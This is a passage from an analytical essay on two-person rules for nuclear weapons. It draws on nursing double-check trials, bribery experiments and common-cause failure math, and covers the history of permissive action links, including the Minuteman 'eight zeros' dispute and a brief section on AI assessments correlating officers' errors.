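Boredom is probably only part of the explanation. An Air Force review after the Minot flight found a service overstretched by 17 years of war, and none of the 15 missile trainees in one discussion group wanted the job they were training for. Tired or unwilling people will still tend to drop the dull checks first, especially when nothing has gone wrong for years. The evidence is also biased, since only cases that came to light can be studied. Nobody has published figures on how often crews keep the rule or how often they break it undetected.

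Outsiders exposed several of these lapses. A convoy crew at another base found the warheads, a maintenance worker reported the sleeping officer, and investigators looking for drugs discovered the cheating. People who do not share a unit's habits may be more likely to notice them, but they do not always check. For example, the B-52 also came from Barksdale, but its crew inspected only one pylon.

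## When a second person adds a second judgment

There is no public data on how often one launch officer catches another's mistake, and serious errors with nuclear weapons are too rare to yield a rate. Hospitals have better data because nurses give medicines so often, and many hospitals require a second nurse to check the riskier drugs, so researchers can compare one checker with two. Economists have also run laboratory games that compare how one official and two officials respond to a bribe. The hospital studies deal with honest mistakes, like the one at Minot, while the bribery games are closer to a plot between two officers.

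### Two nurses and one dose

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson planted errors in the care of a simulated patient. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give one of two drugs. Hospital policy required two nurses to check insulin but only one to check midazolam, a sedative. Of the insulin pairs, 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the midazolam pairs. All the insulin pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the midazolam pairs.

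This apparent large benefit may exist only because nurses are warier of insulin. The sample was also so small that the difference in catching the wrong dose could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the pairs who had to double-check still missed the wrong dose.

A larger trial avoided the problem with the drugs. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), researchers ran 41 simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each nurse sometimes checked alone and sometimes took part in an independent double check, in which two nurses separately verify the drug, the dose and other details. The medicines gave the nurses 640 chances to catch an error. They caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when double checking independently.

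If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and their misses are unrelated, a pair should miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, so adding a second nurse produced about half the gain that unrelated mistakes would have.

Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from double checking, catching 63% of errors alone and 83% in a double check. Less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% in a double check, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the reason was social loafing, which means trying less hard when somebody else shares the task. The less experienced nurses did 26% better alone than when they went first in a pair and knew a colleague would check after them.

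Practice on real wards is looser. In 2016 trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one for 36. For another 3,296 they did a primed check, in which one nurse tells the other something about what she should find, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. (The count is so high because it includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.)

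The nurses could choose whether to double-check the remaining doses. They double-checked about a quarter, and those doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37 for the rest. Perhaps they asked for help when they were unsure, so the second nurse had a real question to answer. More careful nurses may also be more likely to ask.

Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to fewer errors. Another was the insulin trial, which they counted as showing no significant association. The third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that double-checking fails. Few of the studies had recorded whether the two checks were independent. Hospital paperwork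 doesn't establish independence either, because, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, a record of a completed check does not show that both nurses thought about it.

A difference in rank can make a check fail even when both people are paying attention. A junior nurse may notice a senior colleague's error and not challenge it, as observers saw in the insulin trial. The blast door case at Malmstrom suggests that rank can have a similar effect in a missile crew.

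Some second checks work. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomized trial in which pairs of emergency doctors who systematically reviewed each other's cases had fewer adverse events, mostly because there were fewer near misses. Precise instructions also help. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

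### Pairs who take bribes

Many companies and governments follow the four eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a transaction. The usual argument is that a briber then has to corrupt both. If each official would accept a bribe a quarter of the time and they decide independently, both would accept only about 6% of the time.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this on 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then either return the favor or do nothing. Returning the favor cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In other versions of the game, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice,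 they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could block the corrupt one.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, the deals succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. In the messages, talk of profit displaced concern for the public.

Part of this difference is that pairs were better at keeping a profitable arrangement going over ten rounds, since an official who took the money and did nothing counted as a failed deal. The result therefore does not mean that pairs were nearly twice as dishonest. Other experiments had partly similar results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found groups more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, although German women were less corrupt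 in groups. When experimenters made the briber a pair instead, they saw no effect in a single round and smaller bribes over repeated rounds.

Two launch officers would gain no money from a rogue launch, and unlike the players, either could report the other. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often officers would conspire. They do show that multiplying two people's probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when the two can talk and both stand to gain. Crews in other launch centers can inhibit a launch without talking to the plotters, so they are probably better protection against a conspiracy than the other officer in the same center.

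Leniency also has social rewards. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) let participants overstate their performance for money and gave each a leader who could check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them more in a later investment game. This happened when leader and subordinate both profited from the cheating, but not when the subordinate cheated at the leader's expense. The Malmstrom officers who shared test answers also benefited together, and anyone who reported them would probably have lost friends.

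### More guards, less security

Sagan argues that adding people can do harm. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard might be working for terrorists. Guards who count on each other may all become less alert, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

Sagan uses aircraft engines to show how an added part can be dangerous, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane this way. If failures are rare, a plane with two engines crashes about 0.8 times as often as a plane with one. A plane with three engines crashes about 1.2 times as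 often as a plane with one, because the third engine increases the risk of fire more than it reduces the risk of losing power.

His example of overconfidence is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weakened two rubber seals in a booster rocket and both failed. Managers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had first supported postponing the launch, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the second seal backed up the first. Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch, instead blames the decision on rules and an engineering culture that had made the risk seem normal.

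Don Norman, who writes about design and human error, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people reviewed the spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better, though one crash isn't enough evidence for that.

Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's conclusion depends on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn changed only the size of the reduction, to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. He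 also pointed out that a site with very few guards can't spare two people for every critical task, so hiring more may make a two-person rule possible.

The effect of adding a person depends on what that person can do. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman 2006) separates failures in which one part brings down another from failures in which an outside cause hits several parts. An extra guard with a gun and a pass can cause the first kind, but a keyholder who can only approve or refuse has much less opportunity to, since refusing never launches anything. Such a keyholder can still make the others careless, but they would have to become very careless to cancel the benefit. If one person acting alone wrongly approves 10% of improper requests, each member of an independent pair would have to wrongly approve nearly 32% before the pair did worse.

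Outside causes are harder to avoid. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument on a computer in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, overconfidence alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system vulnerable to a fault that affected all the guards at once. Because the model is built on Sagan's own hypotheses, the result clarifies his argument but does not show how real guards behave.

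### A mistake that both people share

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for common-cause failures. Let p be the chance that one person wrongly approves a request, and let b be the fraction of that chance that comes from a cause common to both people. The common cause fools both with probability bp. What remains of each person's error rate is (1 − b)p, and both make these separate errors together with probability ((1 − b)p)². The chance that both wrongly approve is therefore about

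bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With p = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. The next table keeps p at 0.1 and varies b.

| Share of errors with a common cause (b) | Both of two approvers err | All of three approvers err |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Adding approvers soon stops helping, because the risk can't fall below bp. If b were 0.2, all four checks at Minot would have failed together about once in 50 times, instead of once in 10,000.

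Choosing better people doesn't solve the problem either, unless they are also better at spotting the shared error. If careful selection cut p from 10% to 1% and left b at 0.2, both approvers would err about 0.2% of the time. That is much safer than before, but it is about 20 times the rate the formula for independent errors gives, compared with less than three times at p = 10%. Engineers met the same problem in nuclear power plants, where the backup channels of a typical reactor protection system were orders of magnitude more likely to fail together from a common cause than by coincidence.

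Nobody knows b for launch officers. A value of about 0.6 would fit the 2026 nursing trial, but that figure also reflects loafing, and some errors are hard for anyone to see.

### Two officers and one AI assessment

Armed forces increasingly use AI to process intelligence, support targeting and help plan operations. Suppose an AI system reads satellite images and intercepted messages and reports that an enemy is preparing to fire. Two officers read the report, and both must approve a strike. If nine-tenths of each officer's errors come from believing a wrong report, b is 0.9, and the second officer cuts the chance of a wrongful strike only from 10% to 9%.

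The report primes both officers' checks by giving them the result they should find. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes this worse because it leads both officers to accept the same errors. An officer who distrusts the report may also have no other information to rely on.

AI could still make each officer more accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a safer pair. Suppose it cuts each officer's error rate from 10% to 4% but raises b from 0.2 to 0.9. The chance that both wrongly approve then rises from 2.6% to 3.6%. With b at 0.9, the AI would have to bring each officer's error rate below about 3% to make the pair safer.

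Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that having a "human in the loop" is an inadequate safeguard. They want officers to be able to reject an AI system's output and to see which model, data and rules produced it. They also want doubtful or high-stakes cases to go to more senior people, and no output to trigger an attack by itself. They offer no experiments, and their main worry is that a commercial supplier could gain control over military decisions. But a second officer would also need access to the underlying data to form a separate view, and sending a doubtful case to a general adds little if the general reads the same summary.

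If every approver uses the same AI model, one bad update from its supplier could mislead all of them on the same day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the broader point that institutions which rely on shared models or decision pipelines may fail together. A second model from another company might help, but not if both models use the same faulty intelligence.

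American missile warning uses independent sensors, which would offer less protection if one AI system merged their feeds and officers saw only the merged result. It would be better to give one officer the original evidence and have them write down a judgment before seeing the AI's. That officer could still be wrong, and a forged document could still fool both officers, but they would not both be relying on the same summary.

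None of this matters much for a rogue launch, because an officer whose partner starts turning a key without an order can tell that something is wrong without an intelligence assessment.

However, separate judgment takes time. Independent checks in the 2026 nursing trial added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and reviewing raw intelligence would take far longer. An independent reading of the evidence is therefore realistic mainly for attacks that can wait.

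## How permissive action links work

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a weapon from being armed by anyone who lacks the code. Unlike a two-person rule, it does not depend on people noticing a wrong act and objecting to it. PALs won political support after members of Congress toured bases in Europe where very little prevented allied pilots from using American bombs.

### The sentry and the four aircraft

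In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. American law let allies fly the aircraft and operate the missiles but required the United States to keep possession of the weapons. In a letter to President Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called this custody system "fictional". Chet Holifield, who led the trip, told a closed session of the committee that friendly nations had custody for all practical purposes and that the Americans had "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about spies and saboteurs, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which foreign officers seized the weapons.

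Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went along as a consultant, was the scientist who reportedly advised a sentry in West Germany to shoot at the bombs. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew remembered four armed aircraft on five minutes' notice and one American soldier, 18 or 19 years old, with a rifle. He asked what the soldier would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes. The soldier would have had moments to decide whether to fire on an ally. Agnew gives no advice about shooting in the interview's account, so that part of the story may have changed over the years.

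Agnew wrote a report proposing an electronic lock inside the bomb. He took the idea to Don Cotter, a Sandia engineer who had worked on that model of bomb, and the two demonstrated a rough version to the committee. It malfunctioned, showing a green light instead of the red one they had planned, so they changed what they said to match and did not mention the fault. The committee supported the lock.

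Agnew said he had invented the PAL, but others were working on it too. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the Livermore weapons laboratory had started research on the problem by about 1958, partly in connection with work at the RAND Corporation. Stevens, a retired Sandia safety engineer, recalls "spirited competition" between the laboratories over who would design the advanced versions. Sandia eventually got the main responsibility and adapted Livermore's more tamper-resistant design.

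Many officers took the lock as a sign of distrust and feared that the code would not arrive. Agnew remembered one exception, an Air Force general named John Stevenson. Stevenson had to keep weapons without locks together under guard, but locks would let him spread them out without worrying about somebody using them, which would make them harder to destroy in one attack. This was a good military argument, but it also meant that commanders might use the added safety to justify riskier deployments.

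### What Kennedy signed

Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 on June 6, 1962. It covered nuclear weapons that the United States had dispersed, or would disperse, to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Popular accounts often treat it as an order to lock every American nuclear weapon, but it did not cover missiles in silos at home. Minuteman's enable code has a separate history.

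Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had offered five options in the memorandum that the White House attached to the order. The narrowest would have locked only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate takeoff. Wiesner expected that to take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which added all the American forces' own weapons in the European theater, including those in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964.

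Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing precautions partly achieved the first aim. The available locks would add "probably decisive" protection against a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorized use by troops. But fully achieving the fourth aim would require more research, including on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. The locks Kennedy ordered were therefore not meant to stop a hostile government's engineers indefinitely.

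The committee that had pushed for locks thought the order went too far. By September 1962 the administration had asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks, and Holifield complained that the order included weapons on American ships, "completely in our own hands". General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that locks made little sense where no foreigner could reach the weapons. Holifield had wanted protection from unreliable allies, while Wiesner's third aim also covered American troops.

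Communications were also a reasonable worry. Holifield's group found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A weapon whose unlocking code had to travel over such a line might be unusable just when war started.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs instruct the American commander there to destroy or disable them if anyone tried to fire them without the president's permission.

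### Two governments and two keys

Britain already had a different kind of shared lock. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, whose warheads stayed in American custody. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch, and a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch a missile.

The arrangement was a two-of-two rule with the British and American governments as the keyholders, so neither could launch without the other. But the equipment required only the two metal keys, not proof that the governments had agreed. If British troops had overpowered the American officer and taken his key, it would have worked for them too.

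A PAL can close this gap because the officer at the site need not know the code, so an attacker who captures him gains nothing. But if headquarters releases the code to the American custodian in the field, as Wiesner's plan allowed, a PAL gives little more protection than a Thor key.

### Where the lock sits

A permissive action link (PAL) has to control something the weapon needs in order to work, because a padlock on a storage crate protects a bomb only until someone opens the crate. Agnew's proposal put a coded switch in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon. The switch would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right code through a connector within the crew's reach.

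The stronglinks that guard against accidents are also switches that normally stay open. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) compares them to drawbridges over a moat. A PAL is an additional barrier, meant to prevent unauthorized use.

According to Stevens, the main difference between a safety switch and a PAL is when each should close. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, because an accident could happen at any time before that. A PAL should allow arming as soon as possible after a proper order, so that the crew is ready. If one switch did both jobs, either the crew would have to wait too long or the weapon would lose its accident protection too early. Sandia therefore kept the safety and PAL hardware separate and assigned them to different groups of engineers.

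The Air Force ran into this conflict with a model of the B61 bomb carried by F-4 fighters on NATO alert. The aging F-4 had no equipment to send the bomb's safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. The Air Force chose instead to have crews disable that safety device when they loaded the bomb. The bomb then stood on peacetime alert with only one of its two protections against accidental nuclear detonation. A working PAL would not have made up for this, since Sandia did not design PALs to withstand fires and crashes.

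The signals also differ in how secret they are, as Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs from published documents and never held a security clearance, explains in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). The safety signal is an unclassified 24-bit pattern that no plausible accident would produce. It doesn't need to be secret because it guards against accidents such as fires, but a PAL code does because it guards against people, who could use a published code.

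Details of a weapon's wiring also need protection, because a two-person rule or a lock is weaker against an insider who understands exactly how the weapon works. In 1961 Stevens examined the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons and found they described the electrical systems in extreme detail. He considered this an Achilles heel, because many copies went to people who did not need the information.

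### From tumblers to twelve digits

The first locks included ordinary mechanical combination locks. On some bombs, the lock covered a socket for a plug that the crew needed to arm the weapon. Wiesner meant these locks to be temporary, for weapons that engineers could not easily fit with anything better. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the lettered categories of later PALs as follows.

| Type | Code | Main features |
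|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | Combination | Tumblers, no electronics |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch; mostly gone by 1987 |
| Category B | 4 digits | Crews can operate it from the ground or the aircraft; later versions limit wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | One code; limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes; limited tries |
| Category F | 12 digits | Several codes; limited tries |

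The length of the code matters less than the limit on wrong tries. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and someone who could test one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If the lock allowed only five tries, the chance of guessing right would be one in 2,000. With six digits it would be one in 200,000, and with twelve, one in 200 billion. (The five tries are only an example, and the calculation assumes that one code works.)

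Sources differ on what happens after too many wrong codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout, which on some category B locks lasts until someone resets the device. Bellovin describes a weapon that permanently disables itself. Both may be right for different models. A permanent shutdown is safer if a thief has the bomb, but a flustered crew with a genuine order could disable its own weapon by repeatedly mistyping the code.

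A weapon's lock can accept several codes, so headquarters can release one that unlocks a group of weapons in one place without unlocking the whole arsenal. According to Bellovin, other codes let crews test a lock, change its code or disarm the weapon. Some weapons also have a command disable feature, which lets guards make a weapon unusable if, for instance, enemy troops are about to overrun them. With this feature, the sentry in Agnew's story could disable a weapon instead of relying on his rifle.

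The Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes PALs as requiring two different codes, entered at about the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone. This can't be true of every model, since its own table lists category C as having a single code. With a single code, commanders can get the same effect by giving two people half each. The protection then depends on how people handle the code, and it disappears if one of them learns both halves.

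### What outsiders have worked out

The official definition of permissive action links (PALs), the list of PAL categories and the devices' broad purpose are well documented. The internal workings of modern PALs are secret, and the published explanations are mostly educated guesses. Bellovin labels his own explanations as hypotheses.

His first hypothesis is that a PAL acts as a gate, keeping several switches open so that electrical energy can't reach the detonation system until the right code closes them. The earliest versions might have used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, which were simple and reliable by 1962. Newer ones would use a microprocessor, and the code might also be the key that decrypts signals from the sensors that detect a real flight. Several published sources hint at a design of this general kind.

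In the second hypothesis, the weapon lacks information that it needs. The designers would encrypt part of the timing data or the computer program that controls detonation, and the PAL code would supply the key. This would be stronger protection than a gate, which a thief might find a way past by studying its parts, because studying the weapon wouldn't reveal a key that was never in it. However, encryption helps only if the weapon can't work without the encrypted information. Bellovin found no published evidence for encrypted timing and thought it would be very difficult with some weapon designs.

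His general lesson for computer security, drawn from the first design, is to find the one path that every use must take and block it. The lesson holds even if he has guessed the details wrong.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could defeat a modern PAL. Bellovin concluded that people could bypass early models with difficulty but apparently could not bypass category F. But Agnew said in 2005 that people with physical access and enough time could get past such devices, however clever the design. He had run Los Alamos in the 1970s and knew far more about weapons than Bellovin did, but he was speaking generally and had been out of government work for years. It seems safest to treat a PAL as a way to give guards time to recover a stolen weapon.

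### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

One popular story credits Kennedy's order with the invention of public-key cryptography. In ordinary cryptography, the sender and receiver share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, each person has two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A related method, the digital signature, lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the public key can check who sent it. Digital signatures would be attractive for nuclear orders because a launch crew could verify an order without holding a secret that a thief could use to forge one.

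Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public key cryptography in 1976. According to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said the agency had known it a decade earlier. In 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired NSA chief cryptographer, told a conference that Memorandum 160 had been the basis for the invention. Gus Simmons, who had worked on nuclear command and control at Sandia, agreed.

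The best reason to take the story seriously is that Frazer and Simmons were both in a position to know. But a few minutes earlier, Simmons had said that he first learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. Bellovin (1993) asked soon afterward why Simmons hadn't already known about it if the NSA had invented it for nuclear weapons.

The memorandum offers almost no support. Bellovin found one possible clue in Wiesner's remark that the locks would "deter" unauthorized use by troops. Perhaps a signature would deter troops because it would prove who had given the order. Bellovin's copy had large deletions around that sentence. In a fuller copy, the neighboring passages are about who should hold the combinations and whether hastily installed locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner probably just meant that troops are less likely to try to use a locked weapon.

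PAL codes are also too short for public-key cryptography. Lectures on communications security for NSA staff, dated 1981 and later released by the Department of Defense, give the length of a usable public key as around 1,000 bits, while a 12-digit PAL code contains about 40. According to Bellovin, engineers built a prototype PAL with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it. The NSA could still have used the method elsewhere in the system, to authenticate orders or to deliver PAL codes.

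The lectures make even that look doubtful. The lecturer put quotation marks around "invention" when he described the private sector's invention of public-key cryptography, which suggests that someone else had it first. But he then listed its drawbacks and concluded that the agency was "not yet prepared to accept" it as the wave of the future. That would be odd to write about a method the agency had developed for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, although he may not have known about every secret project, and censors have removed parts of the text.

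The earlier inventors were probably British. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's own history center, credits James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of Britain's signals intelligence agency with secretly developing public-key cryptography by 1973. He also describes an internal NSA memorandum from October 1976 that assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's publication. The memorandum traces the idea to the British work and, in his account, mentions no American predecessor. Bellovin still thinks the NSA might have invented digital signatures, which the British did not, but no document released so far shows that the NSA did.

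### Twenty years of fitting

Wiesner had expected to finish the European program by August 1964, but ten years later some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs. Bellovin describes an apparent standoff in 1974 between the army and the air force of one of those countries over American nuclear weapons, which was close to the colonels' revolt that Holifield had feared.

Around 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. This was partly because some weapons were hard to convert. Nuclear artillery shells and demolition charges had little room for new equipment, and redesigning a weapon that would soon be retired may have seemed wasteful. Official lists also included mechanical locks as PALs, so a report that every weapon in Europe had a PAL could be true even though half of them had only a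 mechanical lock.

### Submarines

The Navy resisted outside launch codes longest. Until the 1990s, the crew of an American missile submarine were required to have an order to launch, but they did not need a code from outside. If enough of them had agreed to act without an order, they could have launched using only what they had on board.

There were decent reasons for this. A submarine at sea has no foreign pilots or soldiers near its weapons, and nobody is likely to capture it. A launch also requires many crew members to cooperate. Above all, submarines exist to retaliate after an attack has destroyed other forces and perhaps the government, which is when a code is least likely to get through.

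Communication with a submerged submarine is also very slow. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit per minute for the extremely low radio frequencies that reach deep water, so a 12-digit code would take about 40 minutes. A submarine can receive faster signals closer to the surface, which made the slow rate less of an obstacle. Wiesner's point that a code can travel with the order also applies here, so the lock has few drawbacks unless the government wants the crew to be able to fire when no message comes.

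Bellovin reports that the Navy had added a use control system to its submarine missiles by 1997. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and a surprise attack on Washington seemed much less likely. That made it easier to accept a small risk that a proper order would fail in return for protection against a rogue crew. The system controls the launch from the submarine rather than locking each warhead with a PAL, so an American submarine warhead can be under coded control without appearing on a list of weapons with PALs.

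The bombs that the United States keeps in Europe for its own and allied aircraft are now B61-12s, which replaced older versions of the B61. Several of those had category B or D locks. The new bomb very probably has a coded lock too, since allied pilots may still have to carry it, but the details of its use control are classified.

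## The dispute over the Minuteman code of eight zeros

A Minuteman missile will not respond to a launch command until its crew has sent the right enable code. In an article by Air Force Global Strike Command, an officer who manages these codes compares enabling a missile to cocking a single-action pistol. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, maintained that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force denies this. Old technical manuals and a declassified history settle much of the dispute.

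### The claim and the denial

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on Minuteman in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) quotes his response when he learned that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set all the locks to zeros: "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

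McNamara's anger is good evidence of what he had believed, but he was reacting to Blair's account and could not confirm it. Blair's evidence was his service in the early 1970s. He recalled a launch checklist that required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed a digit other than zero into their capsule's panel. He wrote that SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. In remarks on Arms Control Wonk (2008), he also mentioned the fear that an attack on headquarters would cut off the codes.

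The story spread widely online in 2013, and Congress asked the Pentagon to explain. The Air Force answered in a document, reported by Foreign Policy in January 2014, that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. *The Nuclear Launch Code* (Commonplace Facts, 2020) reports that the document described enabling and launching as "separate and distinct processes" and said that launch centers do not store the codes. The article also quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who reviewed Blair's information and thought he was right about the "major historical narrative", in which SAC resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use. Lewis's view supports Blair's account of SAC's attitude, but it doesn't establish what the zeros did.

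### What the manuals show

In his 2015 rebuttal, Blair quotes the unclassified Minuteman operating manual as revised in June 1973, when he was still in the Air Force. It includes a picture of the launch enable panel, with eight thumbwheels for entering a code, all set to zero. The manual lists 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". When a crew member turned a triangular switch near the wheels 45 degrees to the right, the panel made a "secure code for enable command" available to a second panel, which transmitted the command.

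The launch checklist in the same manual has a step for turning that switch but none for entering a code, and it does not mention an unlock code at all. A crew following it would therefore have fired with the wheels where they already stood. (The step Blair quotes covers only the switch, so the instruction to double-check the zeros rests on his memory.)

A manual dated March 1978 lists the normal setting as P7P7P7P7P7P7 instead of zeros, and a new step, 16A, requires a crew member to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Like the zeros, the new setting was only where the wheels rested in peacetime. But the zeros could stay in place during a launch, whereas a crew now had to replace the setting with an unlock code they did not have.

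The comparison has a weakness that Blair does not mention. The 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III, so some of the differences might come from the missile rather than the date.

SAC's history for 1977 makes that explanation unlikely. It describes Rivet Save, a program that let one officer sleep on duty, and lists two changes needed to prevent an unauthorized launch while that officer slept. SAC had to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. It then had to install a new panel that could enable a missile only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. SAC's historians finished this account in August 1978, long before the dispute over the zeros began. It is the best evidence in the dispute, because SAC would not have needed to remove a capability that its launch centers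 never had.

### A secret code or an unused dial?

In his 2004 column, Blair called the zeros the "secret unlock code", which implies that the missile required exactly those digits. The documents fit better with an arrangement in which the launch center's equipment stored a real code and the thumbwheels added nothing to it.

In the 1973 manual, turning the switch releases the secure code, and nobody has to dial it. SAC's history describes a code that was in the launch center and had to be removed, which does not sound like a row of zeros. The missile's hardware is also evidence against the zeros. In *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*, Shirriff (2024) describes a mechanical decoder that keeps the first-stage motor from igniting until it receives the right 27-bit code. He thinks it works much like a combination lock. According to *Missile Combat Crew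 Selection and Training*, an appendix to a history of the missile, crews checked this decoder daily with a test code instead of the actual one, so that it could not arm. That account covers several decades, and the practice may be later than Blair's service.

According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, the consoles that the Air Force installed in the 1990s need both an unlock code from the launch order and a secure code held in the panel. If the older panel combined two numbers in a similar way, zeros may have been the setting that left the stored code unchanged, just as adding zero leaves a sum unchanged. This is a guess, but it would explain why crews had to look out for stray digits, since any other setting would have spoiled the enable command.

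If this is right, the Air Force's denial is literally true, because the stored code, not the zeros, enabled the missile. But the denial does not refute the main claim, that crews before 1977 could enable their missiles without anything from outside, and SAC's history confirms that claim. Blair complains that the document presented the later procedure as the one in force throughout the 1970s, illustrated it with the new panel and left out the 1977 change. If he describes the document fairly, Congress got a misleading answer.

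Blair's position had weak points too. He still called the zeros a code in 2015, but pointed out that the manuals contained no reference to unlock codes before 1978. That makes the zeros look more like a setting for an unused function than a badly chosen password.

The dispute over the zeros hardly matters for the security of the missiles, because two officers in a capsule could enable them without outside help whether the code was eight zeros or a long random number in the equipment beside them. It matters more for judging SAC's motives. Choosing a worthless combination would have been deliberate sabotage of the lock, while an unused dial might only mean that SAC had never put the function into service. The documents in Blair's rebuttal establish the setting, but none of them records who chose it or why. The account of the motive therefore rests on Blair's own explanation, which is plausible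 given how SAC felt about locks.

### What the popular versions get wrong

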